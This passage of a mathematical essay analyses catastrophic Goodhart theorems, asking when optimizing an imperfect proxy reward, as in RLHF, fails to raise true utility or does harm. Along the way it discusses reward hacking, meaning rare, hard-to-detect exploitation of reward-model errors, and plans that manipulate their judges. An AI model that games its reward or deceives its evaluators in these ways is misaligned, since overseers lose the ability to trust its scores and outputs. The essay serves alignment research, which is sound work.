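# Independence of Proxy Error and True Utility in Catastrophic Goodhart Theorems

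## What the theorems say and where they use independence

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Recent theorems describe what happens to the thing one wants (the true utility) when something optimizes very hard for an imperfect measure of it (the proxy). Under some conditions, true utility keeps growing, but more slowly than the proxy. Under others, it ends up where it was before optimization, however high the proxy climbs. This failure is called "catastrophic Goodhart".

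Which of these happens depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Several of the theorems also assume that the measure's error is statistically independent of the true value. The people who proved them think this assumption is false in practice, so it matters which results use it.

### Proxy, true utility and error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the example of committees that count citations because nobody can write down a formula for being a good scientist. The quality the committee cares about is the true utility, V, and the citation count, put on the same scale, is the proxy, U. The proxy error, X = U − V, is the effect of everything else that changes the count, such as a fashionable field or colleagues who cite one another.

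The most important example for AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Developers start from a base model, a language model that already writes fluent text. People rate its answers, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Here U is the reward model's score, V is how good the answer really is, and X is the reward model's error, caused by too little data or the raters' biases.

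U, V and X are random because their values depend on which outcome is drawn before any optimization. The outcome could be an answer from the base model or a scientist from the whole pool of applicants. Terms like "independent" and "heavy-tailed" describe U, V and X under this initial draw.

The error X is independent of V if its distribution is the same at every value of V, so the average error, its spread and the chance of an extreme error are the same for bad outcomes as for excellent ones. A weaker condition is that the error is unbiased, meaning that it averages zero at every value of V, or E[X | V = v] = 0 for all v. Suppose a committee misjudges mediocre scientists by up to ten points in either direction but excellent ones by at most one point, and the mistakes average zero in both groups. The error is unbiased but not independent of V, because its spread shrinks as V rises. Zero correlation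 is weaker still, since it only rules out a straight-line trend between X and V. Independent error with zero average is always unbiased, and unbiased error is always uncorrelated with V, but the converses are false.

The other definitions concern tails, meaning the probabilities of extreme values. Let F̄(x) be the probability that a quantity exceeds x. The quantity is heavy-tailed if e^(sx)·F̄(x) goes to infinity for every s > 0, which means that F̄ falls more slowly than any exponential. It is light-tailed if F̄ falls at least exponentially fast. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while lognormal distributions and power laws are heavy-tailed. A normal variable exceeds its mean by ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws, whereas a power law with F̄(x) = 1/x³ exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws and 100 once in a million. A language model with a limited text length has finitely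 many possible outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which proves the six theorems at issue here, calls a reward heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

### Two models of optimization

A theorem about strong optimization needs a definition of it, and Kwa and colleagues use two.

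Threshold selection keeps only the outcomes whose proxy score U is at least t. The question is what happens to their average true utility, E[V | U ≥ t], as t goes to infinity. Examples of threshold selection include a committee that shortlists only the most cited applicants and an agent that picks at random among all the actions it finds acceptable.

The KL penalty is closer to how developers train language models. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy π and a base policy π₀ it is the sum over outcomes of π(x)·log(π(x)/π₀(x)), so it is large when π often does things that π₀ almost never does. The developers maximize

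E[U(π)] − β·KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A short calculation with Lagrange multipliers gives the solution, when one exists:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x)·exp(U(x)/β).

The best policy reweights each of the base policy's outcomes by the exponential of a multiple of its proxy score. Lowering β steepens the reweighting, which is what stronger optimization means in this model. If V and X are independent and normal with variances a and b, the reweighting raises the average of V by a/β and the average of X by b/β. Each rises in proportion to its variance because the reweighting depends only on the sum of V and X.

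### Results that do not use independence

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with an average above M and a KL divergence of less than ε from the original. The construction moves a little probability far out into the tail. For example, a proxy reward with the power-law tail 1/x³, starting at 1, has an average of 1.5. If the policy changes so that one answer in 10,000 comes from the region where reward exceeds a million, the average rises by about 150 and the KL divergence is about 0.003. Going further out reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain. If one answer in ten million comes from the region above a billion, the average still rises by about 150, but the KL divergence is nearly 700 times smaller.

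This works because moving a fraction c/t of the probability beyond t produces a KL divergence of roughly (c/t)·log(1/F̄(t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. For an exponential tail with rate 1, the divergence approaches c, and for a normal tail it grows with t.

By Theorem 2, if the original distribution is light-tailed, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the average, and the average approaches its original value as the divergence shrinks to zero. For a normal variable with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of at most 0.003 allows the average to shift by at most about 0.08.

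Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from distributions of reward to policies that generate text. A language model adds one token at a time and receives a reward for the finished string, so every distribution over strings has a policy that produces it. Kwa and colleagues upweight each string by a factor that depends only on its reward, which makes the KL divergence over strings no larger than the KL divergence over rewards.

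Together, these results give Corollary 1. If V is light-tailed under the base policy and error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero and their true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. In the numerical example, reward rises by 150, while a normally distributed V rises by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The corollary holds however the error X and V are related, because the KL budget directly limits how much V can rise.

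Such policies would be hard to detect. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 blog post that preceded the paper, points out that they match the base policy most of the time and only very rarely pick an outcome with an enormous score. A commenter objected that training would have to encounter those outcomes, and that such large rewards would be easy to detect as outliers. The post originally described detection as impossible, but the wording was later changed to "difficult".

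Corollary 1 shows only that these policies exist. With a heavy-tailed proxy the penalized objective has no maximum, since reward can rise without limit without increasing the KL divergence, and many other families of policies score just as well. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both go to infinity in training, which might let V grow too. They do expect failure in some common set-ups, such as training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, where Theorem 2 already caps V at a finite level. Their argument that V would then stay near its starting value rests on a toy model with three parameters, which are the quality of ordinary answers and the frequency and severity of reward hacking (exploiting the reward's mistakes). Once reward is large, the most efficient way to increase it within the KL target is to make the hacking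 more severe and lower the quality of ordinary answers. This is a plausibility argument, not a theorem. Bounding the reward prevents the failure altogether.

### Results that do use independence

Theorem 5 concerns threshold selection with heavy-tailed error. It assumes that X and V are independent, that V has a finite average, and that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed: for two independent draws, the chance that their sum exceeds x approaches twice the chance that one draw does. It also assumes that V has a much lighter tail than X, in the sense that tᵖ·F̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) goes to zero for some p > 1. Then

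E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

Selection on an ever higher score ends with the same average utility as no selection at all.

The reason is that one large error is more likely than a large value or a moderate amount of each. Suppose the error X and the value V both have normal densities proportional to exp(−x²/2), and their sum has to reach 6. The exponents add up to −18 for 6 and 0 but −9 for 3 and 3, so the even split is about 8,000 times as likely. Now suppose both densities are proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, and the sum has to reach 100. The exponents add up to −10 if one variable supplies the whole sum and about −14 if the two split it evenly, so the uneven split is about 60 times as likely. If the error's tail is also heavier than the value's, X is huge and V is ordinary in nearly all the uneven outcomes.

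The argument uses independence to get from "V is ordinary" to "V is distributed just as before". Among survivors, the density of V at v is proportional to its original density times Pr(X ≥ t − v), the chance that the error makes up the difference. For the 1/x³ tail and a threshold of 1,000, an outcome with V = 2 is only 0.6% more likely to get through than one with V = 0, so selection barely changes the distribution of V. This calculation uses the same error distribution at every v, as independence guarantees. If the chance of a huge error depended on V, the survivors would come mostly from wherever huge errors are most common, and their average V could be anything, even far below the original average. The condition on V's tail covers the remaining cases, in which V itself is close to t. Because V is so large in these cases, they must be rarer than huge errors by more than a factor of t to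 leave the average unchanged.

Theorem 6 is the optimistic counterpart. If X and V are independent, V has a finite average and no upper limit, and F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) goes to zero, then E[V | X + V > t] goes to infinity. The condition on X holds for normal errors and bounded ones. To pass the threshold, an outcome with V below any given level c needs an error at least one unit larger than an outcome with V above c + 1 does. As t rises, the larger errors become so rare relative to the smaller ones that outcomes with V below c make up a vanishing share of those that pass. This comparison again relies on independence, which gives both groups the same error distribution.

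Error with an exactly exponential tail falls between the two theorems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out the case in which V is uniform between 0 and 1. With an exponential error averaging 0.2, the average V of samples that pass the threshold climbs from 0.5 to about 0.81 as the threshold rises to 1. Raising the threshold further neither increases nor decreases this average.

Kwa and colleagues also checked the pattern at finite selection strength. They drew N outcomes with independent values of V and X, kept the one with the highest sum, and raised N from 1 to 65,536. V had twice the standard deviation of X in all but the most extreme case, so at first most of the variation in score came from real quality. With normal error, V rose steadily with N. With lognormal or similarly heavy-tailed error, V rose and then fell, and in five of the six cases it peaked at around a hundred or a thousand draws.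 With error from a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, V never got significantly above zero. The simulated errors were independent of V by construction, so the experiment doesn't test whether real errors are.

Theorem 4 returns to the KL penalty. As printed, it states that the utility of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero if X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. These conditions are not enough. Let V and W be independent normal variables, and let the error be X = W − V. Every printed condition holds, but the proxy U equals W, which is independent of V, so optimization leaves the distribution of V unchanged for every β.

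The theorem's statement omits the independence condition. The condition appears in the heading above the theorem and in the paper's limitations section, so the omission is a mistake, not a claim to a stronger theorem. The conference proceedings version has the same gap, so Kwa and colleagues evidently did not catch it before publication. The printed proof does little to clarify the matter. It splits outcomes at the median of U, and its last line assumes without proof that the average utility it is bounding is infinite.

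A shorter argument fills the gap. The optimal policy weights every outcome by exp(U/β), which equals exp(X/β)·exp(V/β). If X and V are independent in the base policy, the two factors separate, and V is reweighted by exp(V/β), just as it would be without the error. As β shrinks, the weight moves to higher values of V. The error's tail matters only because the optimum has to exist. For it to exist at every β, the tails of X and V must fall faster than any exponential, which is slightly more than "light-tailed" requires.

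| Result | Model of optimization | Tails | Needs independence? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | KL divergence between distributions | Heavy | No | Huge average at almost no KL cost |
| Theorem 2 | KL divergence between distributions | Light | No | Small KL cost means little change in the average |
| Theorem 3 | KL penalty on a text-generating policy | Heavy-tailed U | No | Some policies get huge proxy reward at almost no KL cost |
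| Corollary 1 | KL penalty on a text-generating policy | Heavy-tailed U, light-tailed V | No | Some of those policies have no more utility than the base policy |
| Theorem 4 | KL-penalized optimum | Light-tailed X and V | Yes, though the printed statement omits it | Utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens |
| Theorem 5 | Threshold selection | X heavy-tailed, V much lighter | Yes | Utility returns to its starting value |
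| Theorem 6 | Threshold selection | X lighter than exponential | Yes | Utility grows without limit |

Both reassuring theorems need independence, and so does the pessimistic result about what selection produces. The other pessimistic result does not need independence, but it is an existence result.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also assume independence "for simplicity" in all their threshold results except one worst-case construction. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sets out to remove the assumption and describes the earlier work, including that of Kwa and colleagues, as relying on it. That description is correct for threshold selection but not for Theorems 1 to 3.

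### Why the authors doubt the assumption

The threshold theorems first appeared in May 2023 in two blog posts by Thomas and Kwa. The first, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, gives the example of people who have an untrusted AI system write research plans and keep the plans that human judges rate highest. V is a plan's real quality and X is the judges' error. Thomas and Kwa list the independence of X and V as one of two "really strong assumptions" and say that real life violates both.

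Their main reason for doubting independence is that complicated or heavily optimized plans are likely to have bigger effects on the world, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate. Both the value V and the error X therefore vary more among such plans than among modest ones, which is enough to break independence. They also give an example of the opposite effect, in which some very good plans may be easier to judge than poor ones because a computer can check a formal proof efficiently.

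The other strong assumption is that optimization works like selection from a fixed pool. Gradient descent favors some solutions over others, and Thomas and Kwa cite experiments in which reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-n selection did for the same amount of optimization. They also raise a more basic doubt, that scores and values may be the fundamental quantities, and the difference X between them an artificial one with no reason to behave simply. For example, if a proxy is calibrated, so that outcomes scored u are worth u on average, X cannot be independent of V unless X is zero.

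In the discussion under the post, a reply to a sceptical commenter explains the independence assumption. Some features of a plan raise its rating and also make it good, such as a working solution to a hard problem, while others raise only the rating, such as sophisticated vocabulary and an optimistic tone. According to the reply, treating the two groups as separate and additive is a reasonable toy model, and the features behind a truly enormous error, like a trick that gets the judge to type a huge number into the rating box, probably have little to do with quality. The commenter found this thin and wanted a realistic situation in which independence arises. The authors conceded that they had assumed independence partly for convenience, because the proof was already painful and they wanted to publish and get feedback. They had also set out to study only the statistical form of Goodhart's law,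 in which selection for high scores also selects for lucky errors, and independence is the natural assumption there. They said that the form in which extreme scores lead to actively bad outcomes is more important overall, but they were not modelling it.

In 2023 they expected similar theorems to hold with independence "substantially relaxed". But a year later, in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, they called the assumption the weakest part of the earlier work. Kwa wrote in the comments that it was "required and pretty unrealistic" and that no obvious weaker assumption would suffice. The paper makes the same point with a counterexample in which the error is unbiased and light-tailed at every value of V, yet utility still returns to its starting level.

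Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails, which under Theorem 4 should mean that harder optimization keeps raising true utility. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing small reward models eventually lowers it. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and utility explains the mismatch, though they acknowledge that the tails may be heavier than their sampling could detect, or heavier in the models that Gao's team used.

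## The case that independence is too kind an assumption

Independent error can cancel all the gains from optimization, but it can't leave true utility lower than it was at the start. The assumption therefore rules out the outcome people worry about most, in which optimizing the proxy does harm. If large errors tend to occur with low utility in practice, the theorems understate the danger.

### Why independent error never does harm

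The proof is an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. Fix the error at some value x. An outcome with that error passes the threshold exactly when V ≥ t − x. Since X and V are independent, fixing X does not change the distribution of V, so

E[V | U ≥ t, X = x] = E[V | V ≥ t − x] ≥ E[V].

The inequality holds for every x because removing the lowest values of V can't lower the average. It therefore still holds after averaging over the errors of all the outcomes that pass, so E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V] at every threshold t, whatever the tails look like.

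The same is true of the KL penalty and of best-of-N selection, which draws N outcomes and keeps the one with the highest score. Both reweight outcomes by an increasing function of U, and any such reweighting is a mixture of thresholds.

A model that assumes independence can show that optimization wastes effort, but not that it does harm. A commenter on the post objected to this and, separately, to the word "catastrophic". The authors replied that earlier papers had already formalized how optimizing for one goal can wreck another, and that they found it more interesting that optimization can fail even when error and utility are independent. To show unlimited harm, they would have had to assume a particular dependence, and they couldn't think of a simple one.

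Assuming independence is reasonable, since failure under mild conditions is more surprising than failure under harsh ones. But without independence, the outcome could be worse than in Theorem 5, where utility falls back to its starting value.

### An unbiased error that does unlimited harm

The post's other exercise is to find an unbiased error under which optimization drives average utility to minus infinity. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the follow-up post, gives an answer. V has density 0.5·exp(−|v|), so good and bad outcomes are equally common and the average is zero. When v is zero or more, the proxy is exact. When v is negative, the error is v² − v or −(v² − v) with equal probability. At v = −3, for example, the error is +12 or −12. The error therefore averages zero at every v.

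If v is negative and the coin favors the outcome, the score is v + v² − v = v², so an outcome worth −3 scores 9. If the coin goes the other way, the score is negative. Two groups of outcomes can therefore pass a positive threshold t:

- Outcomes with v ≥ t have probability 0.5·e^(−t) and an average value of t + 1.
- Outcomes with v ≤ −√t and a lucky coin have probability 0.25·e^(−√t) and an average value of −(√t + 1).

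Combining them gives

E[V | U ≥ t] = [2(t + 1)e^(−t) − (√t + 1)e^(−√t)] / [2e^(−t) + e^(−√t)].

The average is about 0.67 at t = 1, −1.3 at t = 4 and −3.9 at t = 9. Beyond that the good group is negligible, because the probability of a really good outcome shrinks like e^(−t), while the probability of a terrible outcome with a lucky error shrinks only like e^(−√t). The average is then roughly −(√t + 1), which falls without limit.

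The harm doesn't require extreme selection. Keeping the best-scoring 8% is already no better than picking at random, and the best-scoring 1.3% have an average V of −3.9. According to the follow-up post, the same construction works for any V with a finite average and no lower limit, provided the error grows fast enough as v falls.

### Limiting the variance

An obvious complaint is that nobody would use a measure whose errors are ±110 at v = −10. The follow-up post leaves a harder version as an exercise, in which the error's variance is at most 1 at every value of V. A rare, large error solves it. Keep the same V, and keep the proxy exact when v is zero or more. For negative v, write a = v² − v and let

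X = a with probability 1/(1 + a²), and X = −1/a otherwise.

The error has mean a/(1 + a²) − a/(1 + a²) = 0 and variance (a² + 1)/(1 + a²) = 1. An outcome worth −3 now has a 1 in 145 chance of scoring 9, and otherwise scores about −3.1, close to its true value.

The same two groups pass the threshold as before, but the bad group is smaller by a factor of 1 + a², or roughly t² near the threshold. That isn't enough to offset the gap between e^(−√t) and e^(−t), so the average still falls without limit, though more slowly.

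| Threshold t | Coin-flip error: share passing | Coin-flip error: average V | Rare error: share passing | Rare error: average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.67 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.3% | −1.3 | 1.0% | 4.4 |
| 9 | 1.3% | −3.9 | 0.015% | 2.2 |
| 16 | 0.46% | −5.0 | 0.0013% | −4.5 |

The rare error is harder to detect. Anyone who checked the top 1% of outcomes would find an average value of 4.4 and conclude that the proxy works very well. Selection becomes worse than chance only when it is stricter than about the top one in 12,000 by score.

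By Cantelli's inequality, an unbiased error with variance 1 has probability at most 1/(1 + a²) of being a or larger, for any positive a. A cap on variance therefore limits how often terrible outcomes get huge scores, but this limit falls only like 1/a², much more slowly than the probability of very good outcomes falls in most distributions.

### The worst case of El-Mhamdi and Hoang

El-Mhamdi and Hoang have an example in which the error's variance is not just capped but identical at every value of the goal. In their setting −V follows an exponential distribution, so V is never positive and averages −1. Half the time the error is a fixed negative number. The other half it follows a power law, and they choose the constants so that the error averages zero and has variance ε² at every v. (The printed proof puts the negative number twice as far out as a zero average requires, but only the positive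 tail matters to the argument.)

Only the shape of the error's tail changes with v, and worse outcomes have slightly thicker tails. The chance of an error larger than x falls like x raised to the power −(3 + 1/(1 − v)), which is 1/x⁴ at v = 0 and approaches 1/x³ as v goes to minus infinity.

This small difference is enough to send the average of V to minus infinity. Write h = −v for how bad an outcome is. Apart from factors that barely vary with h, its weight among the outcomes that pass a threshold m is

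exp(−h − ln m/(1 + h)).

The first term penalizes bad outcomes for being rare, and the second penalizes mild ones for their thinner tails. The balance is near h = √(ln m) − 1, which increases with m.

The average of V falls very slowly, though. With ε = 1, a threshold of 1,000 lowers it from −1 to about −2.4, and fewer than one outcome in a hundred billion passes. A threshold of a million lowers it to about −3.5. The harm has no limit, as the theorem states, but nobody would ever notice it in this example. Selecting one outcome in eighty does more harm in the coin-flip example.

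### Where the survivors come from

All these examples work the same way. As under independence, the weight of each v among the survivors is its original density times the chance of a large enough error, but that chance now depends on v:

f_V(v) · Pr(X ≥ t − v | V = v).

As t rises, the second factor shrinks at different rates for different v, and the values where it shrinks most slowly come to dominate. Selection therefore concentrates on the values where the error's tail is thickest, regardless of the average error at each value.

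The error doesn't need thick tails in absolute terms either for high scores to come mostly from bad outcomes. Suppose V is equally likely to be 1 (good) or −1 (bad), and the error is normal with standard deviation 1 for the good outcome and 2 for the bad one. A score of 5 requires an error of 4 for the good outcome, which is four standard deviations, and an error of 6 for the bad one, which is only three. That score is about 17 times as likely to come from the bad outcome. If both standard deviations were 1, it would be about 22,000 times as likely to come from the good one.

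Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version for best-of-N selection. If V is bounded, the error is normal at each value of V, and its spread is largest at a single value, then the average V of the winner converges to that value as N grows. If it lies below the overall average, the winner ends up worse than a random pick. The reason is that in the logarithm of the probability, the spread of the error is multiplied by the square of the score and the true value only by the score itself. At high enough scores the spread always wins. (If the spread is largest at good outcomes, this works in everyone's favor.)

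They also simulated it, with V uniform and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Of six settings in which the error was widest at low V, four showed a clear downturn by N = 512. The largest drop was 1.9 standard deviations, which left the result worse than random selection. In one of those four settings, the proxy still put two candidates in the right order 83% of the time.

The same reasoning corrects a counterexample in the paper by Kwa and colleagues. There V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. They give the limit of the average V as 0, its starting value. The limit is 1, because within the band the error behaves like independent normal error and selection favors the top edge. If the band lies between −3 and −1 instead, the limit is −1, so selection lowers the average V even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed.

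This also undercuts some of the advice in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which says that anyone relying on an evaluator should have at least one of three things. The first is reason to believe that the evaluator's errors are light-tailed, which is not enough without independence.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the average V of outcomes scoring above a threshold falls to its lowest possible value as the threshold rises. V is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. In the simplest version, the error at V = v is 1 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/v, so outcomes worth 0.01 have an average error of 101. The error is light-tailed at each v, yet the outcomes that score above 100 (about 1% of them) have an average V of about 0.01. Unlike in the other examples, the error is biased, and it overrates worthless outcomes on average.

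Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize that in their family of examples a lighter tail makes V collapse faster as the threshold rises, the reverse of the pattern under independence. But fewer outcomes pass a given threshold when the tail is lighter, and the two effects cancel. When p is small enough, the top-scoring fraction p of outcomes has an average V of about p, whatever the tail's shape.

A KL limit gives some protection against this. Theorem 2 applies to −V as well as V, so if terrible outcomes are light-tailed under the base policy, a small KL budget limits how far the average of V can fall. Keeping the best 1.3% of outcomes, as in the coin-flip example, takes a KL divergence of 4.4, well beyond a small budget.

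### What would make real error widest where outcomes are worst

These joint distributions were chosen to make the error largest where it does the most harm, and the mirror image of each example would make optimization look very good. The examples prove that unbiased error and limited variance don't guarantee safety, but they give no reason to expect harm in practice, because that depends on what real errors are like.

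Thomas and Kwa doubted independence because ambitious plans have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to evaluate. That alone doesn't make selection worse than chance. Suppose that V is symmetric around its average and that the error's distribution depends only on how far V is from that average. Then an excellent plan and an equally terrible one have the same error distribution, but the excellent plan needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, so selection can't do worse than chance. The harm comes from asymmetry, when terrible plans are more likely to get a hugely inflated score than excellent ones are to get a high score for any reason.

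Manipulation is the most convincing source of asymmetry. A review under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that an expert usually judges a research plan well, but that this breaks down if the plan contains "superhumanly clever manipulation and psychological warfare". A plan that manipulates its judge is probably not just a random plan with a lucky score. The authors expected the tricks behind enormous errors to have little to do with quality, in which case something like Theorem 5 applies. But if deceiving the judge tends to go along with doing damage, something like the coin-flip example applies instead. The theorems can't settle which is true, because that depends on what sort of thing fools judges.

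El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest another source of large errors. A test score may have no long upper tail, while the real consequences of deploying an algorithm can be extremely bad. Since X = U − V, a large positive error then has to come from a very negative V. They call this speculative, and I think it proves less than it seems to. A disaster worth −1,000 that scores 1 out of 10 has an error of 1,001, but selection rejects it because its score is low. The harm from selection depends on how often disasters get top scores.

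El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users' tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. The proxy's only error was to treat users as ten times more resistant to this drift than they are. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the algorithm with the highest proxy score, about 61,000, had a true value of 986, while the highest true value among the candidates was about 56,500. They warn that the example is not compelling evidence, and an algorithm far below the best is not necessarily worse than one picked at random.

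For chatbots, the obvious place to look for wide errors is outside the reward model's training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, stresses that a model that predicts well on the original answers may not predict well on the answers that optimization selects. This is a reason to expect wide errors on unfamiliar answers, but it is a reason to expect harm only if those answers are mostly bad.

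Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, build a model on a premise of that sort. They compare an agent that acts without any information with one that competently pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences, and assume that the first leads to a much better outcome. For example, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot maximizing a random reward function would rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues prove that under their conditions a sufficiently capable agent does worse than the uninformed one unless its proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

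If high scores lie mostly among outcomes that only a competent agent can reach, and most of those outcomes are worse than the present, then the largest errors would fall where outcomes are bad, even if no one designed them to. The argument depends mostly on that premise, which is plausible for an agent that can remake the world but much less so for a chatbot choosing among answers to a homework question.

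Evidence from ordinary language models shows little of this pattern so far. Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 answers per prompt on five tasks, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only a few of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all of them in code generation.

But small pools can't reveal rare errors. Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-N results differ by at most N·δ times the range of true reward. For errors confined to the top 1 in 12,000 scores and a pool of 32 answers, the difference is less than 0.3% of that range. An error like the one in the bounded-variance example would be invisible in such data and would start to matter only in a search hundreds of times more extensive.

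## The case that independence is too harsh an assumption

The unlimited harm in the coin-flip example comes from taking the proxy score at face value, and anyone who knows how the errors arise can easily avoid it. Outcomes with a score of 9 are worth about −2.7 on average, while outcomes with a score near 3 are worth about 1.4, the best average at any score. Someone who knew this would choose outcomes with scores near 3 over higher ones.

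Developers can correct scores in this way before optimizing them, and one standard method of fitting a reward model does much of the correction automatically. If the correction is right, selecting high scores raises true utility on average, however extreme the errors are. On this view, independent error is too harsh an assumption because it describes uncorrected measurements. No single author argues for the whole view, which combines ideas from the statistics of measurement error, decision analysis and AI safety researchers' discussions of Goodhart's law.

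### Classical and Berkson error

The threshold theorems assume what statisticians call classical error: U = V + X, with X independent of V. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in course notes based on their textbook, give the example of the Framingham Heart Study, where researchers wanted each person's long-term average blood pressure but had only the average of readings from two examinations. Blood pressure fluctuates, and machines and the people reading them make mistakes. Someone with a very high reading probably has high blood pressure, but probably also had upward errors at the examinations, so the true average tends to be lower than the reading.

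Berkson error works the other way round, with V = U + noise and the noise independent of U. Joseph Berkson discussed it in 1950. *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* (Freedman, 2018) describes his example of a laboratory worker who tries to pipette 10 ml of a preparation into each test tube but puts in slightly more or less. The label on each tube is the measurement, and the true volume varies around it. *Estimation of Nonlinear Models with Berkson Measurement Errors* (Wang, 2004) gives the similar case of a farmer who applies a set dose of fertilizer, where the amount the crop absorbs varies with the soil.

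Tubes with a 10 ml label hold 10 ml on average, and the same calculation applies to any proxy with Berkson error. If the noise averages zero, then

E[V | U = u] = u + E[noise] = u.

The tails of the noise don't matter as long as it has a finite mean. It follows that E[V | U ≥ t] = E[U | U ≥ t] ≥ t, so outcomes that pass a threshold t are worth at least t on average, and raising the threshold never lowers that average.

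Suppose an investor's score for a start-up equals its expected return, and actual returns vary around the score with a power-law tail. These errors can be as extreme as those in Theorem 5, where selection achieves nothing, yet backing the start-ups with the highest scores still pays on average. Selection fails in Theorem 5 because a huge error inflates the score, so choosing high scores means choosing huge errors. The investor's score doesn't contain the error, so picking the start-ups with the highest scores doesn't select for it.

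The argument requires only that E[V | U = u] = u, which is the definition of a calibrated proxy. The noise need not be fully independent of U, and its spread may change with the score.

The definition also shows why a calibrated proxy's error can't be independent of V unless it is zero. Calibration means that X averages zero at every value of U, so X and U have zero covariance. Since U = V + X, this gives Cov(X, V) + Var(X) = 0, or Cov(X, V) = −Var(X). The error therefore tends to be negative for the best outcomes and positive for the worst, even though someone who knows only the scores can trust them.

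### Why least squares produces calibrated scores

Suppose developers collect a numerical rating R for each answer and fit a reward model by least squares, which means minimizing the average squared difference between the rating and the model's score. Consider all the answers that look the same to the model, in the sense that it must give them the same score c. Their average squared error is

E[(R − c)²] = Var(R) + (E[R] − c)².

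The model can't reduce the first term, and the second is zero when c is the group's average rating. If the raters' errors average zero for every answer, that average is also the group's average true utility. The ideal least-squares score is therefore the average of V given what the model sees. For any score u, the answers that receive it form groups whose average true utility is u, so their overall average is also u and the proxy is calibrated.

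A model can be calibrated without being ideal. Suppose the answers it scores 4 have an average rating of 3. Changing their score to 3 lowers the average squared error on those answers by 1, so a model that can make this change will fit the ratings better if it does. Even a crude model that uses only an answer's length can be calibrated, though its scores won't vary much.

Epidemiologists use the same method to correct bad measurements. Freedman describes a diet study in which people reported what they ate on a questionnaire and researchers also estimated their potassium intake from urine. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts the urine result from the questionnaire, sex and age. The equation predicts that a person who reports twice as much potassium as someone of the same sex and age eats only about 21% more. Its predictions have Berkson error, and on a logarithmic scale the true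 values have a standard deviation almost twice that of the predictions.

### Calibrated scores under a KL penalty

The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(U/β) and then rescales, so two outcomes with the same score have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. The mix of good and bad outcomes at each score therefore stays as it was, and only the frequency of the scores changes. In symbols, the joint density of U and V changes from p(u)·p(v | u) to

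p(u)·w(u)·p(v | u),

where w(u) is the rescaled weight. The same holds for any reweighting that depends only on U, including threshold selection, best-of-N selection and the policies that Kwa and colleagues construct for Theorem 3.

If U is calibrated under the base policy π₀, it is still calibrated after such a reweighting. Averaging over all scores then gives E[V] = E[U] under both policies, so any increase in average proxy reward comes with an equal increase in average true utility. That increase is at least β·KL(π, π₀), because the optimum π must do at least as well on the penalized objective as π₀, which means E[U(π)] − β·KL(π, π₀) ≥ E[U(π₀)].

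This seems to conflict with Corollary 1, in which proxy reward goes to infinity and true utility stays put. The two don't conflict because a calibrated proxy can't meet the corollary's conditions. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. For a calibrated proxy and any s > 0,

exp(sU) = exp(s·E[V | U]) ≤ E[exp(sV) | U],

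and averaging over U gives E[exp(sU)] ≤ E[exp(sV)]. If U is heavy-tailed, the left side is infinite for every s, so the right side is too. No exponential then bounds the upper tail of V, but Corollary 1 assumes that V is light-tailed.

In the earlier numerical example, a policy raised average reward by about 150 by very occasionally giving answers with rewards above a million. If that proxy were calibrated, those answers would have true utility in the millions, and average true utility would also rise by about 150. Few people think a chatbot's answers vary this much in quality. If their quality is light-tailed, a heavy-tailed reward shows that the reward model is miscalibrated at high rewards, so the result is more useful for recognizing bad rewards than for defending heavy-tailed ones.

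### Rating noise and the optimizer's curse

Let V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a rating be V plus independent noise with the same distribution. For an answer with a rating of 4, the probability density of V is proportional to

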